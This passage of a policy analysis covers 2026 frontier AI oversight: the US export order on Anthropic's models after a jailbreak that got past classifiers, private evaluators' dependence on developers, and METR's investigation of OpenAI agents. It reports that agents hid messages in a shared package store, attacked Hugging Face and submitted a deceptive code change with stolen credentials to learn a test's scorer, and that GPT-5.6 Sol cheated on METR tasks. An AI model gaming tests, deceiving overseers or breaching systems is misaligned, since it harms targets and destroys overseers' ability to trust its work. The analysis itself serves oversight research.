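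Kessler instead stressed that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he answered that this was CAISI's job.

These accounts can both be true, because Amazon may have discovered the technique and CAISI may have judged how much it mattered. But Kessler described which office normally does such work, and did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter. In a letter on 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators prepared the technical evaluations. Kessler did not answer that question in his testimony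 a month later.

CAISI's role after the order is better documented, though only by Anthropic. The company says the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and an improved set, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought this on 12 June, Lutnick restricted the models despite his own testers' view. If it reached this view later, he acted before his testers had finished. Without CAISI's own report, outsiders can't tell which happened. In either case, he could still have been right to act, since strong safeguards may leave too much risk when the possible loss is large enough.

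#### How the two accounts differ

In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason than a faulty safeguard, which was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). Most of Anthropic's reply was about what one technique could make Fable 5 do, rather than the government's concern about who might use the models.

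Anthropic had useful evidence on that narrower point. It gave the task from Amazon's report to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

Anthropic also explained why it thought the technique had exposed so little. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. The company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the harmful ones. It said Amazon's technique got through the outer part of this margin and reached only routine defensive work. Anthropic saw this as the margin working as intended, though a reader who counts any bypass of a safeguard as a breach would call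 it one.

However, its comparison was limited to the software that Amazon chose. Weaker models matched Fable 5 there, but the same technique might have helped Fable 5 find flaws in harder software where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says that no reported technique exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. That is less reassuring about what a determined intelligence agency might try next, because it covers only the attempts reported by then.

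This defence would also carry less weight under California's SB 53, because the law doesn't let a company discount a risk by pointing to another AI model of the same general kind. Such a comparison was central to Anthropic's case in June.

The company's account also changed slightly. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code. This is a reason not to rely on a developer's first description of a finding against it, though the addition doesn't show that the danger was serious.

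#### Why the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the models, because they could vet about 100 organisations but not the general public.

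Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He publicly cited his export control bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter to Anthropic, he noted that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

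Anthropic put more emphasis on a technical fix. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

The repair, CAISI's tests and the promises all came before the order ended, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. On either side's account, the repair alone does not fully explain why the order ended. If Amazon's technique was as trivial as Anthropic claimed, blocking it made little difference to safety. Blocking one technique also would not have removed the government's fear of foreign intelligence agencies, if that was its main concern. Officials could use the promises with every later model.

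Another possible explanation is the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Officials may have been more willing to believe a finding against a company they already distrusted. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that the worry about cyberattacks was real. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

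When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his export control bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. That threat gives developers a reason to accept CAISI's invitations that they don't have with UK AISI's, although the power belongs to the bureau and the commerce secretary, not to CAISI.

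The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, weaker models could do the same work, so Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

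A common scale would have given Lutnick and Anthropic something more definite to argue about in June. But companies that sell AI models wrote it, and a lenient scale would make government intervention against their products less likely. NIST has long written measurement standards, so its AI centre would be a more natural choice to write the scale. Three days before the order, officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews.

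## Private evaluators and the companies they test

Private evaluators rely on a contract and the developer's goodwill for access to a model, whereas a government institute that loses access can ask ministers for help. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each evaluation, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that the developer can strongly influence the evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the best-known evaluators. These staff know the contracts well but would also gain from the larger auditing industry that the paper recommends.

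### How an outside evaluation works

The developer usually starts an evaluation by inviting or hiring an evaluator. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, in answers to a survey that before releasing its o3 model in 2025, it gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and then the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI says outside teams use their own methods to test for a particular ability. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

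Evaluators often have little time for testing. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers restrict what evaluators can see and set deadlines too tight for a confident assessment. A test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety, especially if it was rushed.

METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, tried a different arrangement in early 2026. Several companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. The exercise was not timed to a product launch, and it covered models that might never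 go on sale.

The Decoder says this report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. So the companies' control over confidential details didn't keep out all the bad news, though readers can't tell what the companies removed.

Developers can reasonably ask to see a report before publication, because evaluators make mistakes and may reveal a trade secret or an unfixed flaw. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They suggest the public could get a redacted version while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, reads the full one.

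What an evaluator can conclude depends on what it can see.

| Access | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on public sale | Tests by any customer | What users can get the released model to do | What newer, unreleased models can do |
| An early or launch version | Outside tests of o3 | That a model has a dangerous ability, before release | Whether a longer test would have found more |
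| Internal models, their reasoning and the company's answers | METR's early 2026 report | How risky a company's strongest models looked at that date | Whether the company's answers were complete |
| Records of an incident | METR's Hugging Face investigation | What the agents did and the reasons they wrote down | How training produced the behaviour |
| Training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Whether training rewarded deception and whether monitors would notice it | What other staff know |
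| Code, internal systems and staff, as an employee would have them | What AI companies promised in September 2026 | Whether the company's account omits something important | Anything the company hides deliberately and well |

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how far readers can trust an audit. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more confidential information and covers the whole company as well as its models. The fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So even a very good evaluation today depends partly on the developer's honesty. The evaluation also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, sometimes within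 days.

### Money and staff

METR's policy is not to take payment from companies for independent assessments. According to CNBC (2026), it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

The policy does allow METR to accept free use of a company's models. METR used about $400,000 worth during six days at OpenAI, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that rate, four months of use would cost about $8 million, more than half of what METR received in 2024. Most evaluations need much less computing than this one did, but an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for expensive model use.

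Other evaluators are commercial. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, raised $40 million in August. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It reportedly turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more useful on its own, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the reported price also shows how much money an evaluator might hope to get from a company it examines.

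People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI from Apollo, and Tomek Korbak joined it from UK AISI. OpenAI dismissed both men in October 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and compulsory disclosure of financial ties, to limit the conflicts of interest these moves can create.

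### Six days inside OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents like this one. The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI to carry one out. It sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

They agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded message boards that agents had used without permission during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators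 were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned fixes.

The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. To check that the set was nearly complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there.

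That check is the best part of the investigation's design, because it let the investigators test how the company selected evidence without trusting the company. Other evaluators could use it whenever they have two sets of records to compare.

#### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

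OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. However, they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, a check OpenAI had never installed. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

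#### What the investigators couldn't do

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed, which would have better tested why the agents acted as they did.

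The investigators also couldn't read most of the evidence themselves. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged a million tokens each, one person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them all, and METR says many transcripts were several times longer than that average. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the same model was behind the remaining 5 per cent of the attackers.

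These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they were. The summaries are therefore weaker evidence of the agents' motives than of how many took part.

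#### What it changed

The investigation corrected the public account of the agents' motives and led OpenAI to hand over much more evidence than it had at first. OpenAI also used the findings in its own report, but METR didn't see that report before publication and couldn't check its claims.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

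METR also admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator that takes no payment.

The narrow scope probably mattered more than the wording. METR had wanted such investigations to examine whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, but that question was out of scope. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a claim no court has yet tested.

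### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began with Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, Anthropic says, the work is urgent, but that it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to try out parts of the arrangement with their own funds.

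Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, while a small evaluator might not be. But Accenture could also hope to sell Anthropic other services, and readers would need to know about any such work to judge its findings. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published a list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

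### Three dismissals

At the start of October, before it had announced any contracts, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him, in person and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

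Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had written in an open letter, and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

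Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information was involved, and the employees' evidence is mostly their own account of private conversations. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can share more than the rules allow while helping an investigator, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against its critics.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluation harder. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. An employee who doesn't know what a colleague did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little.

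The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators that OpenAI named on 16 November.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced the four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably from one evaluator to another.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
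| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and test its monitoring | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

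METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally be able to access code and internal systems much as an employee can. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or endangers intellectual property. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement.

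If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Asking helps evaluators who already know whom they want to interview, but it doesn't give employees a way to report a problem without the company knowing.

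Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo could report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't disclose what the engineer said.

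Other terms are better for Apollo. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

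Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no law required, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. He is right about the shortfall, judging by the published terms, because an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase.

### Do companies gain more than the public?

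Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who criticises a company has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" A company can also use an evaluator's name to reassure customers and legislators, even if it let the evaluator see very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, worries about companies testing their models as a show for the public.

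Evaluators can reply that they have a reputation to protect. METR's report on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, and METR listed its own weaknesses at length. A company that wanted only praise would have had little reason to invite METR back in November. But METR's footnote suggests that the pressure affects tone and emphasis, where readers are least likely to notice it. Readers can therefore judge a report better if they check which questions the company ruled out before they turn to what the evaluator found.

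Evaluators' defenders also say that evaluators give lawmakers evidence, but the timing only modestly supports this. METR's report came out two weeks before Governor Newsom approved SB 813, but the bill was already before the legislature in March 2025. Illinois and Connecticut had passed their laws before the investigation began, and Bauer-Kahan says lawmakers had been moving towards compulsory testing for several years. The evaluators' findings probably influenced how urgently politicians treated the issue more than whether they wrote these laws.

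Companies and advocates had influence too. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and its companion law on auditors. The two companies may want better oversight, or they may expect oversight by IVOs to be less burdensome than direct regulation. Stigler would suspect the second, but the endorsements alone don't show which explanation is right.

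### Competition between verifiers

Supporters of IVOs expect competition for business to push licensed verifiers to develop faster and more accurate tests, and say the government can keep the licence conditions strict. AI Frontiers objects that developers would choose and pay the verifier, so the easiest way to win business might be to test leniently. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, partly agrees. He told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

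The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the regulator can detect it. Suppose a verifier could earn an extra $3 million a year by being lenient, from three more contracts worth $1 million each in profit. If it had a 10 per cent chance each year of being caught and losing its licence, the threat would deter it only if the licence were worth more than $30 million. If the chance were 50 per cent, the licence would need to be worth more than $6 million. Competition between verifiers is therefore more likely to help where the regulator can repeat the tests, and more likely to do harm where the result is mostly a matter of judgement.

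AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This would suit fairly common harms that a court can put a price on. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns and has no past losses to base a premium on. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have also been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, so they may not want the business.

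### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Most of the new laws and contracts concern catastrophic risk from the largest models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that they leave out the harm people are more likely to meet in daily life, which often depends on how an organisation uses a model. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use might need an independent check. A test by the developer can't show whether the screening is fair to that employer's applicants, and the employer rarely has the information it needs from the developer to test this properly.

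They have a stake in this argument. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, runs Humane Intelligence, a company that sells help with evaluating such uses. She gives the example of an AI agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid, for which no standard test exists, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

Frontier evaluators can reply that a catastrophe may be irreversible and that few people have the skills to test for one. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to undo. The division is also incomplete, since Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover addiction to AI and AI's role in self-harm.

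The argument about everyday harm is a persuasive reason to test more AI systems, but a weaker reason to move frontier evaluators to other work. The larger danger is that a legislator takes a frontier evaluator's approval of a model to cover every use of it. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators state in each finding which version, purpose and setting they examined.

### What would make evaluators less dependent

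A central fund would have done little to relieve the pressures METR reported facing in August, because METR already refused payment. The fund could, however, have covered the $400,000 of computing. It would matter more for firms like Accenture that take a developer's money, but its managers would have to choose which evaluators to support, and evaluators might then worry about pleasing them.

California's advisers proposed in November that a public body assign evaluators to companies. This would address METR's fear more directly, because a harsh report couldn't discourage other companies from cooperating if the law required them to. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a scheme that combined assignment with payment from a central fund and repeat checks. But assignment achieves little if the company can still decide what the evaluator sees, so the evaluator would also need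 a legal right of access like the European AI Office's.

Stronger publication rights would have let METR quote more of the agents' reasoning. September's open letter asked for editorial control, and its signatories also want several evaluation groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The groups could then check one another, which is difficult when each has a different task and contract, as at OpenAI.

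An evaluator can keep editorial control without publishing its findings immediately. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which a criminal could exploit and a developer can fix, from behavioural flaws, such as a model being unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing. Transluce promises developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish their rules on disclosing vulnerabilities, so readers can see the rules before a dispute starts.

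Legal protection would help people who test models without a company's invitation. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would shield good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action if they follow accepted practices. Evaluators would then depend less on a company's permission, but only for models they can already access. Safe harbours also wouldn't protect an employee like Korbak, who says he lost his job over his contact with an evaluator, unless lawmakers extended them to company staff.

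Accreditation mainly addresses evaluators' competence. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw accreditation. An accreditor could also forbid conflicts of interest, but it would have trouble judging the quality of a test while the field, which Brown calls "the Wild West", has so few agreed methods. Introducing accreditation too early could favour large firms that are good at paperwork.

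Most of these remedies work best with some legal compulsion, but compulsion can discourage companies from doing more than the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment to satisfy a law. In August, OpenAI went beyond its original agreement by twice inviting METR back and providing more data. A company that was only obeying a legal order might have handed over just what the order listed. A law could reduce this problem by letting investigators widen their requests as they learn more.

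## How well the estimates hold up when tested

Even an independent evaluator with full access to a model has to decide how to count the results. If another reasonable choice would have given a very different number, anyone who dislikes the number can challenge the choice. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers to the same question, depending on how it counted the results.

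### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures:

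chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the values of h and k that best fit the results.

Small differences in success rate on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours should complete an eight-hour task 59 per cent of the time. A model with a horizon of 71 hours should complete it 90 per cent of the time, and one with a horizon of 270 hours, 97 per cent. About seven more successes in 100 attempts would therefore raise the estimate from 71 hours to 270.

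METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
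|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these values robust. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. The lowest value depends on how well METR detects cheating, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. For comparison, METR put the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

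How to score cheating on a test depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, which is the usual rule. But that rule can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. An official who worries about models escaping human control should look at cheating separately, because breaking out of a test's constraints is closer to that danger than finishing the task is.

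METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible given the state of its own measurement, but it meant that an outside evaluator's conclusion depended partly on the developer's numbers.

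Better tests would solve part of the problem. METR could close the loopholes the model found and add longer tasks, although somebody would have to pay experts to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. UK AISI also has too few long tasks for its own time-horizon estimates. It reports that only six of its cyber tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

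The speed of progress may be easier to estimate than the level a model has reached. When the institute left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, its estimate of how long cyber time horizons took to double stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An official could use that range to decide how quickly to prepare, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

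### What ten attempts can show

UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has a simpler result, since the model either takes over the network or doesn't. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become twice as good.

A Wilson interval shows how little ten attempts can establish. It contains every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the rate observed in n attempts:

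|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95 per cent interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for three successes in ten, and about 31 to 83 per cent for six in ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37 per cent of the time, so these results don't prove that the later version was better. It probably was, because it also completed the institute's second network, which no model had done before.

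A regulator can be much more confident that the first version was already dangerous to networks like this one. Even if its success rate were only 11 per cent, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. One with the older Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But a real company might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out, which the simulated network can't do.

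Ten failures would be much less informative. If a model fails all ten attempts, the Wilson interval for its success rate is zero to about 28 per cent, so a law that cleared every model that failed ten out of ten attempts could clear one that succeeds a quarter of the time. A regulator therefore needs more attempts for reassurance than for a warning.

Running more attempts would be an easy remedy. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, about 42 attempts with each version would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At Opus 4.6's price, this would cost about $7,000 for both versions, very little for a government institute. But even 1,000 attempts would only show how well the model attacks this one network.

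### How far behind are Chinese models?

In the spring and summer of 2026, several organisations estimated how many months the leading Chinese AI models were behind the leading closed ones. Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, so their capabilities matter to people worried about misuse as well as those worried about China. The organisations disagreed about how far China trails the United States, and sample size explains little of the disagreement.

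CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but read DeepSeek's own test results as implying a gap of about two months. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimated an average gap of four months for the best open-weight models, and UK AISI estimated four to seven months for cyber abilities.

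| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026, on a general index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter definition |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro on nine tests in five subjects | About 8 months |

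The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not, but not to questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

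CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which protects it from the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It gave equal weight to cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Someone who cares only about hacking would want different weights, and that can change the estimate. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched an American model released six months earlier overall, but on cyber tasks it matched one released only four months earlier.

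Even among cyber tests, the gap varies. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind on the simulated corporate network. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

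The organisations also define the gap differently. Suppose one American company releases a model in January and another releases a clearly better one in April. In May, a Chinese model matches the January one. CAISI and UK AISI count from the release of the model it matched, which gives four months. Epoch AI says it counts from the last day on which the best model was not significantly better than the Chinese one, which gives one month.

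Epoch AI also counts near-ties as catching up. It recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test scores, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average gap is four months under this definition, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

A single release can make an estimate look out of date. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that the gap had narrowed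 to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

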